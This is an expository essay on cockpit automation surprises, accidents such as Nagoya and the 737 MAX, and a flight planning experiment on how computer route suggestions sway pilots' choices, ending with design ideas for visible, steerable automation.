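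A larger study by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, points to the same conclusion. The researchers asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected events. The share who gave a complete and correct explanation ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the event. The event would matter much less if ignorance or carelessness alone explained the failures, so some automation behavior is evidently much harder to understand or much less well taught than the rest.

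### A takeover that came too late and one the autopilot resisted

In January 1992, an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg at night hit a mountain several miles short of the runway, killing 87 people. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) gives the leading account, in which the crew meant to descend at about three degrees but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the number they entered as a rate of descent, 3,300 feet a minute. The pilots used the same knob for both settings, with −3.3 meaning degrees in one mode and −33 meaning hundreds of feet a minute in the other. French investigators considered this mode error a likely explanation but could not prove it.

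At 150 knots, an aircraft on a three-degree path descends about 800 feet a minute, so one descending at 3,300 feet a minute is 2,500 feet too low after one minute. On this account, the pilots needed to take over within a minute or so, and they never did. The autopilot did not stop them from taking over, but they had no reason to do so until they noticed the rate of descent, and the aircraft had no system to warn them that the ground was near.

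The pilots did intervene at Nagoya in April 1994. The copilot of an Airbus A300-600 was descending to land when he accidentally selected the go-around mode, which makes an aircraft climb away from the runway. According to Japanese investigators, the captain noticed and told him to cancel the mode, but it stayed on. Two control surfaces on the tail then worked against each other.

The autopilot was now engaged and set to climb, so it tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the large surface that sets the aircraft's balance, to raise the nose. The copilot wanted to land, so he pushed the control column forward, which moved the smaller elevators at the stabilizer's rear edge to lower the nose. For a while the two surfaces partly canceled each other out. The harder he pushed, the further the autopilot moved the stabilizer. Olson reports that the pilots did not realize this was why the aircraft was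 so hard to control. Eventually the nose pitched up steeply, and the aircraft stalled and crashed near the runway, killing 264 people.

The Nagoya crew, unlike the Strasbourg crew, knew that something was wrong and had their hands on the controls. But pushing on the column did not disconnect the autopilot in that mode, so it was still flying the aircraft when they thought they had taken over. Once it had moved the stabilizer so far, even switching the autopilot off would have left them with a badly unbalanced aircraft close to the ground. Better monitoring might have saved the Strasbourg flight, but the Nagoya crew needed a quick way to disconnect the autopilot and, before that, a clear sign of how far it had already moved the stabilizer.

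Woods and Sarter describe a similar problem in icing or after engine trouble. The autopilot can hide a growing imbalance, as Bainbridge had warned, and the crew may take over an aircraft that is already difficult to fly. A human copilot would probably have told them that it was getting harder to control.

Both accidents also belong to a type that Woods and Sarter call "going sour", in which a series of misunderstandings turns a small, recoverable event into a disaster. The mistake looks obvious afterward because we already know that the stabilizer was moving, whereas the copilot had to work out why pushing on the column had so little effect.

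### "When to click it off"

Woods and Sarter talked to many training managers, pilots and designers, and published paraphrases of their comments. One training manager said the most important thing to learn was "when to click it off". This was good advice for crews like the one at Nagoya. Some pilots persisted too long with a mode that was not working, trying to make it do what they had programmed instead of changing to something simpler.

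The remark also shows how much the trainers had come to rely on takeover. If pilots could redirect the automation quickly and predictably, knowing when to abandon it would matter less. Six pilots in the 737 survey had been unable to leave the approach mode when they needed to. In one case, the controller suddenly asked the crew to hold their altitude and turn 90 degrees left. They selected a new heading and an altitude hold, but neither took effect, so they turned off every automatic flight system. The takeover worked, but it left them without the autopilot during an unplanned turn close to other aircraft.

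Besides fully programming the flight or taking over themselves, pilots could use a simpler panel to set the autopilot's targets one at a time. Experienced pilots in the simulator chose between this panel and the flight management computer based on how much time they had. Soon after takeoff, when they had to join a course leading away from a radio beacon, 13 of the 14 used the panel. When they had to make an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, 11 of the 14 reprogrammed the computer, because they had time and wanted to keep all the targets in one place.

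The panel therefore gave pilots a limited form of steering, in which they gave up the computer's long-range plan but kept the autopilot. Sarter and Woods found that pilots saw the panel as a separate system they could "escape" to when the computer became too complicated. But moving between levels of automation also caused confusion, because a target on the panel could override one in the computer. Five of the six pilots who were new to the aircraft, and two of the 14 experienced pilots, entered a new target at least once but forgot to select the mode that would use it.

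Training managers had little time to teach all this, so many airlines taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service. Woods and Sarter observed that pilots therefore learned the easiest parts in a simulator and the hardest parts with passengers on board. A 1996 review led by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), prompted by the accident at Nagoya, reached a similar conclusion. According to the aviation journalist David Learmount, most pilots told the review team that they had learned to handle automation mainly on the job and that it took about a year to become competent. Woods and Sarter were both on that team, so the review is not independent evidence for their view.

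Pilots developed their own defenses. One quoted in AeroSafety World (2010) described treating the automation "like a bad copilot" and watching everything the aircraft did while it changed modes. This should catch some surprises, but it requires constant attention when pilots have the most to do. The automation tends to save them the most work during the cruise, when they are least busy, a pattern Wiener called "clumsy automation".

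### The designers' reply

According to Woods and Sarter, designers answered this criticism by saying that the equipment had "performed as designed", that the crews had behaved erratically, and that customers had asked for all its features. An Airbus representative complained in 1997 about human factors specialists who made statements against automation "per se". FlightGlobal quoted another Airbus manager, Eddie Racca, as saying that pilots did not realize "the core importance" of the mode display.

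Part of this reply is right. If the leading account of Strasbourg is correct, the autopilot did what the crew had set it to do. Designers also had to keep new aircraft compatible with old ones and satisfy airlines that wanted different features. Critics who blamed automation itself had little evidence from routine flying, where surveys found mostly satisfied pilots.

But "performed as designed" describes only the automation, not how it and the pilot worked together. If similar numbers on a control can mean very different descents, the control still performs as designed when a pilot confuses them. The design could also be improved. Before the Nagoya accident, Airbus had offered airlines a modification that let a pilot disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode by pushing hard enough on the column, but the airline had not yet installed it on that aircraft.

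The evidence also weakens Racca's point about the mode display. Hutchins and colleagues asked pilots whether they always consulted the display to find out which mode was active. Most agreed, but several wrote in the margin that they did not always do so and knew they should. Reminding these pilots to check the display would not make a changed label easier to notice, and the Boeing figures suggest that pilots often miss such changes even when a green box surrounds the label.

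Woods and Sarter thought a mode error requires both a person who loses track of the mode and a machine that gives the same action different meanings. They wrote that "we make no progress if we trade pilot error for designer error". Training can help people keep track of the mode, and designers can make the meaning of an action vary less or make the variation easier to see.

The safety record is the strongest evidence on the designers' side. Olson put the airline accident rate in the late 1990s at less than two per million departures. The rate had fallen dramatically over 30 years as cockpits became more automated, so it is very hard to argue that automation had made flying more dangerous overall. Olson also noted that the rate had improved little in the previous 15 years, despite further advances in automation. With traffic growing at 5% a year, a constant rate would have doubled the number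 of accidents in about 14 years. But the rate fell further after 2000, so automated aircraft had not reached the limit of how safe they could be.

Accident rates cannot settle the dispute, because engines, weather forecasts, navigation equipment and training improved over the same period. *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication* describes a more direct comparison, in which volunteer airline crews flew a simulated mission in either a traditional DC-9 or the MD-88, a version of the same aircraft with a computerized cockpit. *Volume 1* reports that the differences were generally small and all favored the traditional DC-9.

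This result is some evidence that automation did not make crews perform better on a demanding flight, but the differences were also too small to suggest that it was making crews generally incompetent. The comparison covers one mission in one family of aircraft, so it cannot show how the two cockpits would compare over thousands of ordinary flights, where less fatigue and better fuel economy might matter more.

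### How common were these breakdowns?

Critics relied heavily on accidents and reported incidents. These cases can show how a breakdown happens, but they are a poor sample for judging how common it is. Pilots don't report mode changes that go smoothly, which can make breakdowns look more common than they are, and they can't report mode changes they never noticed, which can make breakdowns look less common.

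Even large collections of incident reports have this weakness. The Honourable Company of Air Pilots' *The Future Flight Deck* describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysis that traced 75% of 184 reported automation incidents to displays of the aircraft's vertical path and few to the map displays. This agrees with the 737 survey and the more recent work below, so vertical navigation is probably the main source of trouble. But the figure does not give the risk per flight, because it excludes flights on which pilots used the same displays without difficulty.

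Statistics about human error are easy to misread. Woods and Sarter cite a figure of about 70–75% for the share of accidents in which human performance played a part, and Olson gives 65–85%. Suppose that one decade has 50 accidents from mechanical faults and 50 from human mistakes, and a later decade has 10 from mechanical faults and 30 from human mistakes. The share due to human mistakes has risen from 50% to 75%, even though the number of those accidents has fallen by 20. A high percentage may mean only that engineers have been especially good at preventing accidents from mechanical faults.

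Surveying pilots gives a better idea of how often they become confused. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise* describes Joris Field's survey of 145 airline pilots, who averaged two episodes of mode confusion each per year. Vertical navigation was the largest source. Assuming a pilot makes 200 flights a year, that is one episode per 100 flights, or 10,000 per million. Even at the late 1990s rate of nearly two accidents per million departures, there would be about 5,000 episodes for each accident of any kind.

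The estimate is rough because it mixes periods and depends on memory, but it fits the "funnel" that Woods and Sarter described. Coordination problems are easy to produce in a simulator, happen occasionally in service and very rarely contribute to a crash. Pilots usually notice in time, and most mistakes happen where there is room to recover. Designers can take this pattern as proof that the system works, while Woods and Sarter took it as proof that pilots' skill was making up for weaknesses in the design. Both can be true, but if Woods and Sarter are right, an airline that cuts training puts the low accident rate at risk.

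### Hand flying and the 737 MAX

One response has been to keep pilots in practice. At a meeting reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, an audience member complained that the industry relied on crews to fly manually when something malfunctioned, but normally required them to use the automation from takeoff until a few minutes before landing. The FAA has since advised airlines to give pilots regular opportunities to fly by hand. This addresses Bainbridge's concern about fading skills and should help crews that have to take over suddenly.

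But two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed that switching off the autopilot does not always leave the pilot in sole control. A program called MCAS, which operated only when the autopilot was off, moved the stabilizer to lower the nose when a sensor indicated that the wing was close to stalling. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS, which the crew did not know existed. MCAS lowered the nose, the captain raised it, and a few seconds later MCAS lowered it again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea.

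As at Nagoya, the pilot struggled against the stabilizer's movement. The Nagoya crew could have canceled a mode whose name was on the display, but the Lion Air crew were already flying by hand, so the usual advice to turn off the autopilot could not have helped them. They could have stopped the stabilizer motor with a pair of switches, as a different crew had done on the same aircraft the day before, but they first had to recognize that those switches would solve the problem.

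Before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, pilots had received information about MCAS and instructions to use the switches that cut electric power to the stabilizer. The crew used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that moves the stabilizer. They switched the power back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again. Knowing what MCAS was doing was not enough for the crew to take control successfully.

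Pilot error is a poor explanation for the Lion Air accident in particular, because the gap in the crew's understanding came from a decision to leave MCAS out of their manual. Poor coordination explains it better, but the FAA's response also supports the idea that a machine can have too much authority. Before the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in the United States in November 2020, it required Boeing to change the software as well as the training. MCAS now compares two sensors and acts only once each time they indicate a stall, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

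## Does making people plan protect them from bad machine advice?

The crews at Nagoya and on the 737 MAX struggled with equipment that was already moving the aircraft. A route planner only offers advice, and its user usually has minutes to think about a suggestion and can reject it without disconnecting anything. Its mistakes should therefore be among the easier ones to catch.

The flight planning experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy is relevant to the argument that people should work out their own answer before they see the machine's. Pilots who had to draw their own routes chose a risky one less often than pilots whose computer suggested it. But the numbers were small, and no version of the program had pilots make a plan before seeing the bad suggestion.

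### Three versions of one program

*Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems* describes the Flight Planning Testbed, a program that Smith, Layton and McCoy designed after analyzing how five airline crews worked in a simulator. In the version used for the experiment, one screen showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its possible routes and the weather, either current or forecast for an hour ahead. A second screen listed the altitude and turbulence on each leg of a route and compared the fuel use and arrival times of up to four routes. The program imitated the speed and fuel use of a Boeing 757 so that its figures would not surprise the pilots.

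The researchers built three versions:

- **Sketching.** Pilots drew a route by clicking on navigation points on the map, and the computer filled in the altitudes, fuel and times.
- **On request.** Pilots could sketch, but they could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and have the computer find a route within them. This is a form of steering.
- **Automatic.** Pilots had both of these tools, and each case began with a suggested route already on the screen. The computer had chosen it to avoid all forecast turbulence and precipitation.

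Layton and colleagues randomly assigned 30 volunteer airline pilots, ten to each version of the program. The pilots, all men, came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about half of a three-hour session learning the program, then replanned four flights while thinking aloud. The flights came in the same order for everyone. Afterward, the researchers had each pilot evaluate the full range of possible routes, including those he had not considered.

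The table gives the number of pilots, out of ten in each group. A "kind of route" is a way round the weather, such as north or south of a storm. Pilots counted as exploring a kind of route only if they had a specific flight plan for it on the screen.

| | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: flew the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: explored more than one kind of route | 4 | 0 | 0 |
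| Case 2: flew north, the faster way | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 2: explored more than one kind of route | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3: flew the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: explored more than one kind of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4: flew north, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Case 4: explored more than one kind of route | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### Case 1: how close to fly to a storm

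The first flight had just left the Portland area for Northbrook, near Chicago, and a line of thunderstorms lay across its path. The storms reached 37,000 feet and the aircraft could not climb above 33,000, so it had to go round them. All 30 pilots went north, but they differed in how far they stayed from the storms.

The computer's route turned toward the destination at Dupree, South Dakota, and passed close to the forecast position of the storm. Nearly everyone who could get a suggestion from the computer flew this route. Six of the ten sketchers chose a route that stayed farther north. Layton and colleagues traced the difference to what a sketcher had to do at Dupree:

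1. He had to click on the next navigation point, so he zoomed in on that part of the map.
2. The enlarged map showed two main choices. The leg to Sioux Falls was more direct but ran close to the edge of the forecast storm, and the leg to Redwood Falls, Minnesota, stayed clear of it.
3. With the storm's edge in front of him and a choice to make, he considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One sketcher said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go."
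4. He chose the leg with more room.

Of the 20 pilots in the other two groups, 18 looked at the computer's complete route on the national map and decided it was fine. They had no need to zoom in on Dupree. Every sketcher had to display the network of airways and navigation points, but half of the automatic group never did.

One pilot in the on-request group had decided to go north before he used the computer. When its route appeared, he said, "That looks like about what I would have in mind." He had checked the computer's answer against his own view, much as those who wanted people to think first would have advised. But his view was only a general direction, and the risk lay in the choice of one leg. Planning may protect people only if it is detailed enough to cover the choices the machine could get wrong.

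The researchers had expected that pilots who received a suggestion would think less about uncertain forecasts, but they did not foresee that this would matter in Case 1. They admitted that they, like the pilots, had overlooked the uncertainty. They therefore explained what happened at Dupree only after seeing the results. Their explanation fits what the pilots said and did, but a new experiment would have to test it, for example by giving sketchers a map they did not need to enlarge.

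All the routes in Case 1 were reasonable, so the computer's suggestion did no harm. The computer even helped save fuel. Two of the sketchers left the original route too late and used more fuel, while the other groups let the computer find an efficient place to turn off.

### Case 2: what the sketchers missed

The second flight, from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, also met a line of storms. The detours to the north and south were about equally long, but the southern storm looked smaller on the map. The southern routes that pilots chose used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer, because they had a headwind while the northern routes had a tailwind.

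Four of the ten sketchers went south. Three sketchers had never displayed the winds, so they did not realize the drawbacks of the southern route. One of the four drew a single route, compared it with the original, checked it for turbulence and decided to fly it.

Pilots in the on-request group were even less likely to look at the winds. Only three did, yet nine flew the faster northern route. Evidently they did not need to understand the winds, because the computer could find the route for them. Builders of expert systems had promised this benefit, but the pilots also showed the passivity that worried critics.

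Eight sketchers explored both directions, compared with five and four pilots in the other groups, but this difference could easily have been due to chance. From this, Smith, McCoy and colleagues concluded in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that making people sketch does not ensure that they will explore alternatives or look at all the relevant data, and that a suggestion from the computer does not stop them from exploring.

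### Case 3: a bad suggestion

The third flight was two minutes out of Cheyenne, Wyoming, on its way to San Antonio. Storms covered a wide area, some reaching 43,000 feet. The pilots could try to pass east or west of the worst weather, but both routes had problems.

When a pilot set limits of no turbulence and no precipitation, the computer found an eastern route that ran between two severe storms and very close to where another intense storm was forecast. Summer storms in Texas can grow quickly, and the two severe storms could have joined with the aircraft between them. The computer did not account for this because it treated the forecast as certain. If the pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer found a much better route to the west.

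Layton and colleagues chose the case, which used real weather data, to see whether a bad suggestion would mislead people. Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group flew the eastern route, as did three in the on-request group and one in the sketching group.

The four did not simply accept what they saw. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group explored more than one kind of route, compared with fewer in each of the other groups. This measure may overstate how much they explored, because they began with one kind of route already on the screen and needed to add only one more. Still, several looked for an alternative, found the western one and rejected it.

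One of them first compared the suggested route with the original, before looking at the weather. He then sketched a route to the west and checked it for turbulence. The display showed moderate turbulence forecast up to 29,000 feet during the last third of the flight, so he dropped the western route and took the computer's eastern one. When the researchers discussed the case with him afterward, he said he would prefer to go west.

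One pilot eliminated the western route solely because of moderate turbulence and kept the eastern one by default, without comparing the two as a whole. Psychologists call this strategy elimination by aspects. Moderate turbulence is unpleasant, but the eastern route risked flying into a severe storm. A pilot in the on-request group, who had also received the computer's eastern suggestion first, met moderate turbulence on his own western route. He tried a higher altitude on that leg to avoid it, and he flew west.

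Sketching did not prevent the same kind of mistake. The one sketcher who flew the eastern route chose it through a series of local decisions. From Pueblo, Colorado, he could continue to Tucumcari or Amarillo, and he picked Amarillo because it was farther from a storm. From Amarillo, he picked Wichita Falls. By then he was heading between the two severe storms, and he never reconsidered going west. Planning one leg at a time, which had made pilots notice a risk in Case 1, kept this pilot from seeing the whole route.

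He also based his first choice on the wrong map. He was looking at the forecast map, which showed storms south of Pueblo. But he would pass Pueblo early in the flight, so the current map was the better guide, and it showed no storms there. Other pilots made the same mistake, apparently because they did not notice which map was on the screen.

Another sketcher avoided the storms by going all the way round them to the east, which used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route. Two others each made six attempts before settling on a route, and in the air they might not have had time for that.

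### Case 4: no right answer

The last flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, had to avoid a single storm near Dallas. The shortest detour went north, but the storm was drifting northeast, and pilots normally prefer to pass on the upwind side. Going south took three minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel (368 pounds).

Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three kept to the original route, at a higher altitude. Of those who went north, seven were in the automatic group and five were in each of the other two groups, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers suggested that the computer mattered less because there were fewer sensible routes to choose from.

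One pilot asked the computer for a route twice, setting different limits each time, and both times it suggested going north. He considered how far the storm might move and went south. Another pilot, quoted in Smith and McCoy's progress report, said going south would take three more minutes, "but that stuff's moving to the north". The choice depended on how much a pilot would give up for extra safety. Both directions were acceptable, so neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the computer was an error.

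### Why the researchers rejected "overreliance"

Layton and colleagues thought overreliance on the computer was too shallow a label to explain what the four pilots in the automatic group did, or to help anyone design a better program. If overreliance means accepting an answer without looking further, it does not fit pilots who drew an alternative and checked it for turbulence. Nor does it fit the sketcher who reached the same eastern route without a suggestion from the computer.

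Layton and colleagues explain the results by what each version led pilots to look at. In Case 1, the sketching tool showed pilots the storm's edge as they chose a leg. In Case 3, the automatic suggestion gave pilots a route to fall back on once they had found fault with another. This explanation suggests changing what pilots see when they compare routes. Telling them to trust the computer less, as a manager who blames overreliance might, could have sent more of them south into the headwind in Case 2.

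Still, the label "overreliance" partly fits. The four pilots judged the western route more harshly than the computer's, and the recordings gave no sign that they had considered how the storms on either side of the eastern route might develop. That could reasonably count as giving the computer's route too much credit. But the recordings are imperfect evidence of what the pilots didn't consider, because a pilot can worry about a forecast without saying so. Layton and colleagues showed that overreliance, if that is the right word, can persist even when people do a fair amount of checking.

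This result is relevant to the advice to keep people involved, because the pilots in the automatic group were active by most definitions. In Case 3, more of them explored alternatives than in either other group. But they did this after seeing the suggestion, and four of them still chose a route that, according to Smith and McCoy, they judged to be very poor after the session. Since they could recognize a poor route, the cause was probably not a lack of knowledge about storms, although discussing every option with a researcher may have hinted that they had missed something.

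### How strong is one against four?

According to the abstract of the longer report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". This compares four pilots in the automatic group with one sketcher. If one fewer pilot in the automatic group and one more sketcher had gone east, the figures would have been three and two.

Layton and colleagues reported no significance test for this comparison. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.30. If the two versions had no effect on the choice, a gap at least this large would turn up in about three experiments out of ten. The same test on Case 1, where two sketchers and nine pilots in the automatic group flew the computer's route, gives about 0.005. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a suggestion changes which route people fly, but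 weak evidence on its own that a bad suggestion leads them to fly a bad route.

A larger experiment could have settled the question. If the true rates were 10% and 40%, the researchers would have needed more than 30 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison looks even weaker if the sketcher who burned 24% more fuel also counts as having chosen badly, because two sketchers would then have chosen badly against four pilots in the other group.

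Another reason for caution is that the count for the on-request group changed before publication. In December 1991, with most of the pilots tested, Smith and McCoy reported that four of ten pilots in the automatic group, one of seven sketchers and none of nine in the on-request group had chosen the poor route. The published figure for the on-request group was three of ten. One additional pilot cannot account for three more poor choices, so the researchers must have corrected or reclassified some of the earlier ones.

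The change matters because the on-request group is the only check on whether the automatic display was to blame. With the early figures, the computer's route seemed to do harm only when it appeared automatically, but with the published figures of three and four, it made little difference whether pilots had to request a route.

Even that comparison was not a clean test, because pilots in the on-request group chose their own limits, and these determined which route they saw. In this case, strict limits produced the more dangerous route. One pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation from the start, so the computer gave him the good western route, and he flew it without having to detect any mistake. Some of this group's protection therefore came from choosing limits that suited the weather rather than from detecting bad advice.

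The fixed order of the cases may also have affected the result. The pilots in the automatic group saw two good suggestions before the bad one, which gave them some reason to trust it. That resembles ordinary use, where most suggestions are sound, but a pilot who had just noticed a mistake in the computer's advice might have examined the eastern route more closely.

The pilots liked the program. One said of airline operations staff, "You'd have to kill guys to get them off of it." Like the controllers' praise for ACAWS, the pilots' approval is weak evidence about how well people would catch a bad suggestion.

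### Twenty-seven dispatchers

Layton and colleagues ran the same experiment with 27 dispatchers, who might resist a bad suggestion better than pilots because planning routes is their job. The aim was to find out when the computer's suggestions influenced the dispatchers' planning, for better or worse, and how well they recognized suitable solutions.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) considered the 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots together in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. They concluded that a computer's suggestion early in a person's work on a problem could significantly affect how that person assessed the situation and weighed the alternatives. A poor recommendation caused by the computer's brittleness could strongly influence people to make a poor decision.

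The paper also widened the usual idea of brittleness. A designer may fail to foresee a situation, or may foresee it but wrongly predict what the program will do. The programmers may make a mistake implementing the design. Or the designer may knowingly use a simplified model because a better one would take too much time or money, or because nobody knows how to build it. The eastern route is an example of the last case. The researchers knew their program ignored uncertainty in the forecast, and they picked a storm for which that would matter.

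The dispatchers make the result more convincing because the effect no longer depends on a single profession, but they add less statistical strength than their number might suggest. As an invented example, suppose that nine dispatchers used each version, and that one sketcher and four in the automatic group chose the eastern route, much like the pilots. The combined figures would be two of 19 against eight of 19, and Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.06. Even a near-perfect repetition of the pilots' result would therefore just miss the conventional threshold of 0.05.

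Pilots and dispatchers saw the same four cases, and the computer suggested a poor route in only one of them. With 57 people, the researchers could be more confident about how people respond to that storm over Texas, but they could not tell whether a different mistake, such as an outdated list of closed runways, would be easier or harder to catch. The same team also ran both experiments with the same program, so any peculiarity of its maps or menus would affect both.

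### Would it help to see the suggestion later?

The 1997 paper emphasized suggestions that come early, which implies that later ones might do less harm. The experiment did not compare early and late suggestions. Sketchers never saw a suggestion, the automatic group saw one immediately, and pilots in the on-request group could request one at any time. Some pilots in the on-request group had the computer find a route after only a brief look at the weather.

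A direct test would need a fourth version, in which people sketched a complete route before the computer displayed its own. It would count how many people with a good western plan then switched to the bad eastern one. If many switched, sketching in Case 3 did no more than keep the bad suggestion out of sight.

Either result is plausible. A pilot who had zoomed in on each leg of his own route might examine the computer's route as closely, and he would no longer need the computer's route as a fallback. But he might also have found moderate turbulence on his own route and welcomed a suggestion that seemed to avoid it. The pilot in the automatic group who sketched a western route then abandoned it, so having a good alternative on the screen is not always enough.

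As in Case 2, people who planned first would also spend time on poor routes that the computer could have spared them. They could make up some of the loss if they were willing to give up their plan when they saw a better one. But they would have to tell good suggestions from bad, which users of diagnostic expert systems also found difficult.

### Showing more than one route

Layton and colleagues wanted to keep the computer's help in searching for routes while giving people a reason to examine the result. Their main proposal was that the computer show the best route of each kind, such as one north of a storm and one south of it, and leave the choice to the user, who would have to look at the weather around both. They also suggested dimming any part of the network where turbulence exceeded the user's limit, so that people could quickly see where they could go.

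These displays would help people compare routes, but might not alert them to a danger that all the routes shared. Layton and colleagues therefore suggested that the program should warn about any route that came too close to a developing storm, or not propose it at all. A second person could also check the plan, with the crew reviewing the dispatcher's route or the dispatcher reviewing the crew's. They warned that people might fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one that the computer had not found. Their experiment did not test any of these ideas.

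Some airlines now use programs that resemble the main proposal. Skywise (2026) describes a tool that lets dispatchers at the cargo airline Kalitta Air compare several fully calculated routes in a table showing their economic impact, crew time and validity. In the vendor's own preliminary data, available cargo capacity rose by 2% and flights arrived 41 minutes sooner in the best case. These figures suggest that the tool finds efficient routes, as the testbed did in Case 2, but they do not measure what dispatchers do when the route that looks best is a mistake.

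Another program, Flyways, works more like the automatic version of the testbed. It suggests a route to the dispatcher when it finds one that should use less fuel than the airline's standard route. Fortune (2021) reported that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted only about a third of these suggestions in a trial, and that they sometimes rejected one because they were uncomfortable with the weather. They were evidently willing to doubt a forecast, which most pilots who were given a suggestion in Case 1 did not do.

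Dispatchers at Alaska may have rejected suggestions more often than the pilots did because they could often fall back on a familiar standard route. In the first three test cases, the pilots' original route ran into storms, so a pilot who rejected the suggestion had to find an alternative. The legal duty to make the final decision may also have made dispatchers more cautious. But a high rejection rate doesn't prove good judgment, since some of the rejected routes may have been safe and cheaper.

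According to Aerospace America, Flyways prompts dispatchers for a reason when they dismiss a suggestion and uses their decisions to improve later suggestions. The reasons could show the developers where the program's weather assessment differs from the dispatcher's. But if dispatchers can accept a route without giving a reason, rejecting one takes slightly more work than accepting it, and the developers learn nothing about how carefully dispatchers examined the routes they accepted.

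## Do visible and steerable machines get used as partners?

Pilots in the flight planning experiment could set limits on turbulence and precipitation, but they could not enter doubts about the forecast itself. A pilot who suspected that two storms would merge had to draw his own route. Christoffersen and Woods wanted designers to prevent such problems by making machines observable and directable from the beginning.

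To count as visible, a machine must let users see its activity in relation to the current state of the process, which DESSY's message list made difficult. It is steerable only if they can redirect it smoothly at the moment they see a need. A pilot in the middle of a turn, for example, can't use a setting that takes two minutes to find.

The NASA case studies and the cockpit surprises give this advice some support, because they are evidence that opaque, unsteerable machines cause trouble. Showing that people do better with visible, steerable machines would take separate evidence.

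### One storm and three route planners

With an all-or-nothing interface, a small correction takes as much work as doing the whole task. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), a chapter Woods co-wrote, quotes his objection to this arrangement: "It's not cooperation if either you do it all or I do it all." A pilot who disagrees with one part of a plan has to give up the rest to change it. She may put up with her doubts until something has clearly gone wrong, and then take over late, or she may take over early and lose help she still needs.

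*Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, by Shively, Brandt and colleagues, describes a task in which a pilot chooses between two plans. An airliner with one pilot is flying from San Francisco to Chicago when a storm grows across its route. The dispatcher sends a new route, but air traffic control will accept the flight only if it arrives six minutes later. The pilot's planning program finds two ways to delay the arrival. The aircraft can slow down, which saves fuel but gives the storm longer to move or grow, or it can pass the storm first and then circle, which burns more fuel but makes another detour less likely. The pilot chooses to circle.

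Now suppose that the program offers only the plan to slow down, and that the pilot has just heard another crew report that the storm is growing faster than forecast. (This version and its figures are invented.)

When the pilot can only accept the plan or switch the planner off, she sees a new speed and arrival time but cannot tell whether the plan allows for the storm's faster growth. Accepting it may take her into the storm. If she switches the planner off, she has to work out the timing, the fuel and the place to circle by hand while flying alone.

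A planner that shows its assumptions also displays the forecast's age (40 minutes) and the fuel saved by slowing down (300 pounds). The pilot now knows that the plan leaves out the other crew's report, so she has a good reason to reject it, but she still has to produce the alternative herself. Making a machine visible without making it steerable could therefore lead people to take over more often, though with better information.

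A planner that accepts partial corrections lets her enter "pass the storm before losing any time". It keeps the route and the arrival time, moves the delay to the far side of the storm and shows that the change will burn an extra 500 pounds of fuel. If the planner didn't show its assumptions, she could still correct it, but she would have to guess which part was wrong.

Steering can also make a plan worse. If the other crew was talking about a different storm, the planner will still apply the user's correction and the flight will waste fuel. Displaying the extra fuel required gives her a reason to reconsider, but it won't reveal that she misunderstood the report.

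In *Reduced autonomy workspace (RAW)*, Nylin, Johansson Westberg and Lundberg (2022) warned that people may find it stressful to take over when highly autonomous automation suddenly becomes less capable and the design gives them no support. In their approach, the person and the automation work in parallel from the start, so the person isn't just waiting for a failure.

### What joint work requires besides a good display

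Klein and colleagues looked at relay races, driving in traffic and football coaching to find out what people need to coordinate. They concluded that participants have to intend to work together and that what each does has to depend on what the others do, so two musicians playing the same piece in different rooms are not playing a duet. Participants also have to be able to predict and redirect each other, and they need common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions about the task.

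One of their examples is a convoy of two cars. Bob wants to follow Alice home from a party because he doesn't know the way. Alice has to drive more slowly than usual and avoid complicated shortcuts. But suppose a friend made the arrangement and Bob isn't sure Alice agreed to it. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide she is lost and drive off, and she may circle back to look for him.

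Bob could see exactly what Alice was doing, but the problem was that the two drivers lacked what Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to coordinate, repair misunderstandings and tell the others before dropping out.

Common ground includes a shared record of what has happened so far. The 737 crew lost that shared record without noticing when they leveled off at 29,000 feet but left 31,000 feet in the computer. A machine that helped to repair common ground would have alerted the crew to the mismatch well before the descent was due.

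In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) criticized the ten-level scale usually used to describe how people and computers share work. The scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. A program that narrows the choice to a few options ranks near the bottom, but if the person has no other way to find out what the options are, that program may largely determine the decision. This is a problem for the flight planning researchers' proposal to display the best route on each side of a storm.

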